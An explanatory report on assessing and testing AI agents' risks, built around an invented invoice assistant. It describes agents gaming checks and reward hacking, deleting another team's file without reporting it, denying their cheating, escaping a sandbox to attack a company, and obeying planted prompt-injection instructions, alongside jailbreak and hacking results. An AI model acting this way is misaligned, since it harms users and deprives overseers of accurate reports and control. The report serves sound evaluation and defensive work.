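- underspecification, or how far it can reach a goal without being told how
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no person in between
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective
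- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time.

Checking for underspecification, one of the characteristics Chan and colleagues list, reveals a hazard that an inventory of tools misses, because the hazard lies in the instruction. An assistant told to "pay the invoices due this week" has little room for interpretation. With the same permissions, an assistant told to "keep our suppliers happy" could pay early, accept price rises or promise future orders. Chan and colleagues also draw attention to delayed harms and to people whom nobody considered. However, they do not define levels for their characteristics, which also do not cover what data an agent can reach or who might hijack it.

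A narrower scale measures only the user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, shown here with invented examples for the invoice assistant.

| Level | User's role | What happens with this week's invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The bookkeeper plans the work and asks for help with single invoices |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the pile, and the bookkeeper can take over at any point |
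| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the work, and asks which bills matter most |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant asks only when it is stuck or an action needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant decides everything, and the bookkeeper can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A highly capable agent can stop for approval at every step, while one that has only a calculator can run unsupervised and do little damage. An agent's autonomy level is therefore a poor measure of risk on its own, although *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels as part of a scheme for sorting agents into risk tiers. Feng and colleagues also note that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs only a quick approval to do so carry similar risks. They worry that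 a badly behaved agent could exploit approvers who have stopped paying attention.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, warns that people may rely too heavily even on agents at level 1. It also shows that the scales are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" at level 3 for the user, whom a fairly independent agent consults, while another scale uses it at level 2 for an AI that acts only when a person calls on it. A supplier's claim that its product is "level 3" is therefore meaningless unless the supplier names the scale.

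OWASP's guide is the most useful of these descriptions for finding attacks. It lists 17 threats and leads the assessor to them through six questions:

1. Does the agent work out its own steps? If so, attackers may change its goals, it may misbehave in pursuit of them, and its actions may be hard to trace.
2. Does it rely on stored memory? Attackers may plant false memories, or invented facts may spread from one decision to the next.
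3. Does it act through tools? The six threats here include tool misuse, excessive privileges and malicious code.
4. Does it depend on checks of identity? Someone may impersonate a user or the agent.
5. Does it need people? Attackers may overload reviewers or use the agent to deceive them.
6. Does it work with other agents? One compromised agent may mislead the rest.

The question about people leads to a scenario much like that of the invoice assistant. An attacker's hidden instructions cause an office assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user trusts the answer and makes the transfer. Requiring the user's approval doesn't prevent this, because the user relies on what the agent reports.

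But OWASP's descriptions of 15 of the 17 threats involve an attack or a compromised component. An agent's own mistake, such as misreading a total, has no obvious place on the list, and none of the six questions covers whether anyone can reverse an action or whether bystanders could be harmed. An assessor who relied on the list alone would prepare much better for attacks than for ordinary mistakes.

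Chu's survey sorts 116 papers on agent security by how long the attack takes to unfold, as well as by the part of the system under attack, in seven layers from the model up to governance. Slow or dormant attacks on groups of agents, on their suppliers' software or on governance cover six of the resulting grid's 28 cells, about a fifth, but account for only 9 of 144 entries, or 6%. Chu alone assigned papers to cells, so the exact count is uncertain, but the imbalance is large. A lack of published attacks in this area is not a sign of safety. The survey deliberately leaves out people who misuse AI, so that source of harm needs a separate search.

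### Adding one permission

Suppose the bookkeeper lets the assistant update supplier records. The model, the instructions and the payment tool stay the same, but the assistant can now change the bank details on file.

Before the change, a fraudster who sent "our new account number" had to get the bookkeeper to approve a new payee. Now the assistant can update the record of a supplier the company has paid for years. The next payment goes to an existing payee, so the approval rule does not apply. Updating a record and paying a known supplier are both permitted, and the harm comes from combining them. Goel calls this a composition risk, and Chu treats it as a basic difference between attacks on agents and attacks on chatbots.

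Other rows change as well. A misread digit used to cause an error in one payment, but in the supplier record it affects every later payment to that supplier, including those that staff make by hand. A dishonest employee can have the assistant change an account number and then blame the software.

The assistant's profile on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's broad scales could stay the same despite this, because it works as independently as before, on the same kind of goal and in the same field. They do argue for reassessing agents regularly in each deployment, because new tools can alter an agent's profile even when the base model stays the same. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an independent body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. They say a new tool, such as one for changing a database, could invalidate the certificate. For the invoice assistant,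 a simpler safeguard is to extend the approval rule to changed bank details and have the bookkeeper confirm them by calling a number already on file.

### The whole system or the model?

The supplier-record example shows the main reason to assess whole systems. Testing the model alone could not have found the gap in the approval rule, because the rule and the permission are not part of the model. Fina makes the related criticism that existing risk frameworks are still based on what a model can do, although an agent usually causes harm over a series of steps.

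In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) at the AI-security company Enkrypt AI tested a restaurant receptionist built from one agent and a stock adviser built from several, running each on four different models. They generated 120 hostile scenarios for each of seven risk areas and concluded that a system's architecture, rather than the choice of model, drives its pattern of weaknesses. The experiment only partly supports this conclusion. The two systems differed in purpose, tools, software framework and number of agents, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Four models are also too few to show that the choice of model matters little in general.

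The opposing argument is that some hazards come from the model and recur in every product built on it. If a model tends to follow instructions it finds in documents, then an invoice assistant, a travel agent and a coding tool that use it all start with the same weakness. In nine of ten runs of Goel's experiment, the agent followed instructions planted in a file. Chu describes a more extreme case, in which an attacker hides a backdoor in a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and every product that runs the model then contains it. Thousands of companies would duplicate each other's work if they looked for such faults separately, and most could not repair them, since only someone who can retrain the model can change its weights.

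This is a good reason to test models in addition to assessing systems. The developer can measure how often a model misreads a 1 as a 7, but only the company knows that it has connected the model to a bank account. The company therefore needs the developer's findings to fill in its hazard table. It also needs to know when the developer replaces the model, because an error that was rare in the old model may be common in the new one.

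## How are an agent's abilities and conduct tested?

Once a company has listed its agent's hazards, it can test for them, but it has to test three questions separately. Can the agent do something dangerous, such as break into a bank's network? Will it carry out a harmful request, such as an employee's order to forge an invoice? Does it do harm that nobody asked for, such as marking unpaid bills as paid so that fewer look late? Testing for attacks by outsiders who plant instructions in what the agent reads requires different methods.

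A refusal means something different in each kind of test. In a test of harmful requests, it is the result the tester hopes for. In a test of ability, it leaves a gap in the data, because a model that declines to attack a network may or may not be able to. In a test for unrequested harm, there is usually nothing to refuse because the request is ordinary. An agent can also do well on one test and badly on another. A weak model might agree to every criminal request but lack the skill to carry any of them out. A stronger model might refuse those requests but delete a colleague's files when asked to free up disk space.

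### How a test is built

Suppose the company wants to find out whether its invoice assistant would cheat to make late payments disappear. A test could go like this:

1. The tester writes a task: get the number of overdue invoices to zero by Friday. Three of the twelve overdue invoices have no purchase order, so an honest assistant can't pay them and has to report that it fell short.
2. The tester prepares a test environment, here an isolated copy of the accounting software with invented suppliers and a pretend bank.
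3. The assistant gets the tools and permissions it would have in real use. If the tester leaves out email, the test can't reveal that the assistant would send suppliers misleading messages.
4. Software records every tool call and every reply, along with any reasoning the model writes down. Researchers call this record a trajectory or a transcript.
5. The tester scores the run, resets the environment and repeats the test, because the same model may act differently next time.

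The simplest way to score a run is to inspect the final state. A short program compares the ledger with the pretend bank's records, and an invoice marked as paid without a matching payment is evidence of cheating. The program needs little computing power and gives the same result every time, but it would miss an assistant that tried to pay a sham supplier and failed only because the bank rejected the account number. Checking the record of the run against rules, such as never requesting a payment without a purchase order, can catch these attempts, but only if someone thought to forbid them.

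Some questions are hard to reduce to a rule, such as whether an email to a supplier was misleading. Testers often give these to a second model, which acts as judge. In their tests of a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o apply five to seven yes-or-no criteria to each run, such as whether the agent had disclosed personal data without authorisation. The score was the share of criteria that the agent violated:

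r = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

where each *c* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and *K* is the number of criteria. People then reviewed the runs that scored above 0.6. This has an awkward consequence. An agent that wiped a database and did nothing else wrong would violate one criterion out of five, score 0.2 and escape human review. The researchers also compared the judge with manual scoring on 200 responses per system. Agreement was strong at high scores and weaker in borderline cases.

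A judge's mistakes distort the measured rate of misconduct most when misconduct is rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the judge catches 80% of the bad runs but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. In 1,000 runs, it flags 8 of the 10 bad runs and about 50 good ones, so the measured rate is almost 6%. People can remove the false alarms by checking every flag. NIST, the US standards agency, did this when it searched old test transcripts for cheating, but it warned that its tool could still have missed cases. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its automated monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it would miss. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

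Cheating can also be measured without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds cheats into an existing set of command-line and coding tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. The count covers only the cheats the designers planted, and an agent may find others.

An agent's score depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the marking. Kumar and colleagues first ran their draft scenarios on a baseline agent with strong safety instructions, and replaced any that provoked nothing worrying. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it means a company can't use the 65% privacy risk they report for systems of several agents to estimate how often its own agent would leak data in ordinary use.

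### Simulated tools and working ones

An agent under test needs something to answer its tool calls. In ToolEmu, GPT-4 writes the replies, working from a description of each tool and the record of the test so far. A tester can describe a new tool in a paragraph and try it the same day, which makes it practical to examine tools that would be dangerous or expensive to build. The first version had 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. Most cases give the agent an ordinary but incomplete instruction. Another model then scores whether the agent did something risky instead of asking or checking.

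However, the simulator can invent results that real software would not produce. It may contradict a balance it generated three steps earlier, or accept an input that real software would reject. These mistakes, along with errors in the model's scoring, could explain why human reviewers did not confirm some of the failures that ToolEmu found.

OS-Harm, which Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues published in 2025, uses a working computer instead. The agent operates real programs on a virtual machine, including an email client, a code editor and a browser, so a file it deletes is actually deleted. The 150 tasks are divided among misuse by the user, planted instructions and the agent's own misbehaviour. Using real programs removes the problem of invented replies, but scoring remains difficult. A model judges whether each run was safe, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators with an F1 score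 of 0.79. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that were unsafe with the share of unsafe runs that the judge flagged. If the two shares were equal, the judge would miss 21 of every 100 unsafe runs, and 21 of every 100 flags would be false.

Web-based tests use copies of websites. SafeArena (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) has 250 harmful tasks on four sites and 250 harmless ones for comparison. GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks. An agent on such a site faces long menus, irrelevant posts and forms that reject its input. A simulator would leave out much of this unless someone asked for it.

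Working environments take longer to use than simulated ones, but the computing can be fairly cheap. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one long run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in the AI Security Institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the institute spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest network.

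A test environment with working tools also has to contain the agent. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A simulated tool can't cause that kind of accident, because it isn't connected to a real system that the agent could break into.

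It makes sense for a company with a new agent to use both methods, searching widely with simulated tools and then rebuilding the worrying cases in a copy of its real software to confirm them. A clean result in the simulator deserves less trust, since the simulator may never have produced the odd reply that would have made the agent fail.

### Will the agent carry out a harmful request?

AgentHarm was an early attempt to measure this for agents. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, including researchers from the security company Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute, published it in 2024. It has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and variants of the wording bring the total to 440. Each task takes several tool calls. In one, the user wants a fake passport, and the agent has to find a forger on the dark web and arrange the delivery. The tools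 are small programs that return ready-made replies, so the agent doesn't contact real people.

A judge model first checks whether the agent refused. A checklist for each task then gives partial credit for the steps the agent completed, such as calling the right tools in the right order with the right details. A model answers only narrow questions in the checklist. Each malicious task also has a harmless counterpart, which shows how well the agent does similar work when there is no reason to refuse.

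Here are two invented agents that each receive 100 harmful requests.

| Agent | Refused | Tried and failed | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Agents A and B are equally dangerous if judged by completed crimes, but A is far safer if judged by refusals. Neither measure is enough on its own, because A refuses most of the criminal tasks, while B never refuses and fails only when it lacks the skill to finish. If B's developer swaps in a more capable model that also never refuses, the number of completed crimes could rise from 40 to nearly 100.

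Early agents' lack of skill limited the harm they could do. Kumar and colleagues cite results from WebArena, a set of ordinary web tasks, in which GPT-4 agents succeeded 14.41% of the time and people 78.24%. An agent that can't reliably use a website will usually fail to commit fraud on one, so a low harm score from that period is weak evidence that safeguards worked.

Scoring refusals and completed steps separately also shows whether a model can still do a task after a jailbreak, which is wording that gets it to do what it would normally refuse, or is too confused to give useful help. AgentHarm's 2024 results showed that models of the time could still do the tasks. With a simple jailbreak template, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 48.9% to 13.6% and its harm score, the average credit for completed steps, rose from 48.4% to 72.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score rose from 13.5% to 68.7%.

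Those models are long out of date, and newer figures come from other tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the set itself. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that went online in December 2026, gives outside estimates for jailbreak attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. It estimates the chance that such an attack succeeds within one attempt at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

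Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave. In the November 2026 round, only 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts worked, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. Participants could try repeatedly, and they averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. Few criminals would make that many attempts by hand, but software could.

These newer numbers measure only whether the safeguards failed. AgentHarm also measures how much of a long harmful task the agent then completes. That second measure has become more important as agents have become more competent, because when a safeguard fails, the user now gets more capable help.

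### Can the agent do something dangerous?

Ability tests aim to measure the most an agent can do. The clearest recent example is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an agent has to break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in, so a model has to discover one.

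Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models hacked a network on their own in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although more time or different prompting might have helped. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior in its ranges before.

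The test's conditions limit what can be concluded from it. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services or real users. Automated controls were running, but no security team was watching and responding. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can find their way through a well-built network from the inside, but it doesn't show whether they could stay hidden from people defending one.

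Another test suggests that staying hidden is where the models have improved least. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports success rates on separate tasks:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The table also helps to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol could do well on single tasks but fail Zero Energy every time. A model that succeeds at 85% of steps would complete a chain of 20 independent steps only about 4% of the time. A modest gain on separate tasks can turn constant failure on a long task into constant success, so a tester who measures only the separate tasks would have little warning of the change.

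Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its safety framework, and the AI Security Institute considers its own results consistent with that rating. One criterion for the tier is that the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The two assessments used different targets, and no common scale measures how hardened a network is. Zero Energy had been through an expert security review, but the accidental head start makes it easier to attack than its design suggests. The institute plans separate tests starting from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

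#### Why testers switch the safeguards off

The institute tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. With the safeguards on, the tester would have trouble telling whether a failed run meant that the model could not break in or that it refused to.

The answer also matters in practice because safeguards can fail, as the jailbreak figures show, and some users face weaker ones. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses less. Such abilities will also spread beyond the companies that control access. The Decoder reports that models whose weights anyone can download trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones. Someone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

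The drawback is that the result describes a product most people can't use, as the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report on the range, states in its abstract. The result can therefore overstate what a member of the public can get from the model. To estimate the risk of an attack from 12 successes in 12 runs, an assessor would also need to know how many people try, how often the safeguards stop them and how well the victims defend themselves. The institute regards its results as a minimum for the models' abilities, since better tools or more computing time might allow them to do more.

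#### How long a task can the agent finish?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a more general ability with a metric called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The agent may finish much sooner.

To find it, METR has people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve through its successes and failures. In the method that METR published in March 2025, the curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

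p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever the slope.

In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly a tenfold increase each year.

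A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, so the figure overstates what the model can do reliably. If the slope *β* is 1, close to that of the best model in early 2025, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 7 hours. For a 99% success rate, the tasks would have to be as short as 16 minutes, and a company that lets software pay its bills may want a higher rate than that. The slope for current models may differ, and paying bills is different from the software tasks used to measure the horizon.

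A long time horizon is also not harmful in itself. An agent that can do the equivalent of three working days' work alone could build a company's website or plan a break-in to its servers. For a risk assessor, a longer horizon mainly means that the agent can take more steps between human checks and could finish a wider range of harmful projects if someone asked.

Cheating can distort measurements of an agent's abilities. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for runs in which an agent solves a task with information that the testers did not intend it to have and that a realistic setting would not provide, such as an answer it looked up. If nobody reads the transcripts, such a run counts as a success and the cheating raises the agent's ability score.

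### Does the agent do harm that nobody asked for?

Most of the recent figures on unrequested harm concern cheating, or "reward hacking", in which the agent satisfies the checks on a task but defeats the task's purpose. Gray Swan's tracker has a benchmark for this that covers 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal's report on the launch describes scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

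| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences are unreliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide where a model cheats. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as one that cheated occasionally in all 25. The first model would be safe for a company whose work never resembles that scenario but useless if it always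 does. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which a buyer should check before comparing averages.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't check whether they agree that each case is cheating. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

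A model with a low score may still cheat sometimes. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July 2026 and found that all of them cheated. The institute used a narrower definition than Gray Swan's, counting a model as cheating only if, without being prompted to, it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The two findings are compatible because a model that cheats once in 100 runs still counts as a model that cheated. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, so questioning the agent at the end can't replace checking the record of its actions.

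#### How far cheating stands for other misconduct

Cheating may be a sign of wider misbehaviour. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, so the two can share a cause. But Gray Swan's own tests suggest that a model with a low cheating score may still behave badly in other ways. Its ranking of models on planted instructions is quite different from the ranking on cheating, with Google's newest models among the strongest. Li and colleagues also found low agreement between safety rankings of 12 models.

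The website behind Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports from users about agents misbehaving. A language model sorted the reports into categories that can overlap, labeling 43.4% as "overeagerness", 17.2% as "destructive actions" and only 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people who post on programming sites are not typical users. The categories also differ from those of Gray Swan, whose agent with the shared storage would probably count as destructive here. Even so, a company that tested only for cheating would probably miss much of what annoys and harms users.

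The benchmarks also miss ordinary mistakes. If an assistant reads €1,840 as €7,840, it has made an error but has not cheated, so a benchmark for reward hacking would rightly not penalize it. To find such errors, the company has to run the assistant on many routine invoices with known totals and count the wrong payments. This test is easy to score and may be the most useful one for this agent.

All these rates also come from agents that work alone, and agents often behave worse in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in total. Agents that rarely cheated on their own did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect persisted when agents moved to a new problem with an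 empty shared record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. If the company runs several assistants that read each other's notes, it should test them together and delete rejected cheats from the shared record instead of leaving them there with a warning.

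## How is an agent's resistance to planted instructions measured?

A fraudster emails the company an invoice that looks mostly ordinary, but one passage tells the invoice assistant to send the customer list to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the fraudster has stolen the list without a password or any access to the company's computers. This attack is indirect prompt injection, which US government testers also call agent hijacking.

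### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

The model receives the invoice and the bookkeeper's request through the same input and processes both in the same way. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), treats this as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Developers can mark where outside material begins and ends, and train the model to give that material less authority. But training only makes the model tend to follow those marks, and no software enforces them.

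Training the model to ignore every instruction from outside wouldn't work either. Genuine invoices also contain instructions, such as to pay within 30 days and quote a reference number. The assistant has to follow these and ignore the fraudster's, and the only difference is whether the bookkeeper would want them followed.

A picture can carry the planted passage too. If the invoice arrives as a scan, the model reads the words from the image, and a filter that checks only the text of the email misses them. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots takes in whatever is on the screen, including advertisements and comments that strangers wrote. (A user who puts their own harmful request into a picture poses a different problem, because there the attacker is the user.)

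### What the tests count

A test needs a legitimate task, an attacker's goal, and a place where an outsider could plausibly put text. The tester runs the agent and checks whether it did the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves the goal.

The best-known test of this kind is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four simulated settings: an office suite with email and a calendar, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker's goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 629 cases. In the bank setting, for example, one task is to pay a bill saved in a file, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

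Short programs check the final state of each setting, for example whether money moved. The designers avoided using a model as judge because a planted instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They had the same worry about ToolEmu's use of a model to simulate tools.

AgentDojo uses three measures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack without doing anything for the attacker, and the attack success rate. Comparing four invented agents shows why a tester needs all three.

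| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to use most tools | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Stops at any email that contains an instruction | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| Capable but easily fooled | 90% | 45% | 48% |
| Capable and resistant | 90% | 86% | 2% |

On attack success alone, the first agent ties with the last, and the second beats both. The weak agent may try to follow every planted instruction, but it can't carry out the attacker's task any better than the bookkeeper's. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, while the weaker ones often failed at the attacker's goal even when they tried to follow the planted text. A company that upgrades a weak model could therefore see its attack success rate rise even though the new model is no more likely to try to follow planted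 instructions.

One remedy is to give the agent the attacker's goal openly, as an ordinary task, and see whether the agent can achieve it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this check as part of AgentDojo, which by then offered more than 900 pairs of tasks and attacker goals. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, identifies the second agent in the table. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn includes outside instructions that help with the task, so an agent that ignored them all would do badly.

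AgentDojo's early results also varied widely from case to case. Against an agent running on GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, but attacks never fully achieved one goal in the travel setting, which required two unrelated actions. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on which goals the designers included. These tests covered only text, and Debenedetti and colleagues listed agents that process images as a future extension.

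### What changes when attackers adapt

In January 2025, CAISI published tests built on AgentDojo. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. Staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios and adding more serious attack goals, such as running a stranger's program on the user's computer and copying all of the user's cloud files.

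The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute to design attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for. Because the model was the same throughout, the 11% rate reflected the age of the attacks more than the safety of the agent.

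CAISI also repeated its attacks. Across five goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some goals must have been much harder than others. The goals also differed greatly in severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. CAISI recommends examining the rate for each goal as well as the average. The company with the invoice assistant would learn little about either polite emails to strangers or theft of its customer list from a rate that combined them.

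### Public competitions

A competition gets many more people to look for weaknesses than a laboratory can employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran with the AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with prizes worth $171,800. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts got an agent to break its rules, and attackers succeeded repeatedly against every model.

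Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, and planted instructions 27.1%. For attacks seeking forbidden actions rather than forbidden information, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose when to use each method, so the gap may partly reflect the scenarios they chose, but its size suggests that chat-only tests are easier for an agent to pass than tests with planted instructions.

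These percentages count user sessions. The overall rate was 12.7% by that measure, but dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%. The same competition could seem alarming or reassuring to a reader who saw only one figure.

A later competition dealt only with planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The agents called tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through screenshots, where the attacker's text appeared in places like sidebars and advertisements. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and then gave the user no sign of it in its final message. This makes the test harder for the attacker and closer to a real theft, which the thief would want to hide.

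Attacks succeeded against every model at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the screenshot scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models weren't consistently more resistant, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

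Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. This is only partly right, because the rates also average in beginners' failures, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert with the same information could do better than the average.

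The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark made from attacks on weak models will therefore overstate how well strong models resist attacks.

Claude Opus 4.5's measured resistance can vary widely with the choice of test. The table adds a Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and a browser test in which Anthropic gave an adaptive automated attacker 100 attempts per environment.

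| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competition on planted instructions | All attempts, by beginners and experts | 0.5% |
| Rerun of successful attacks | Attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success with one very strong attack | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | Attacks the model encountered | 8.0% |
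| Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards | Attacks the system encountered | 1.4% |

None of these figures is wrong, and none of them is "the" attack success rate of the model.

### Injection results in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 give unusually detailed results for agents that browse or operate a computer. The table draws on the cards for Claude Sonnet 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September). All figures are for models that reason before acting.

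| Test and model | Attempts | Did attackers adapt? | Result without injection safeguards | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live contest, Sonnet 5 | One week of attempts by expert attackers, 11 scenarios | Yes, against the live model | 0.19% of attempts | Not tested |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Yes, to these scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
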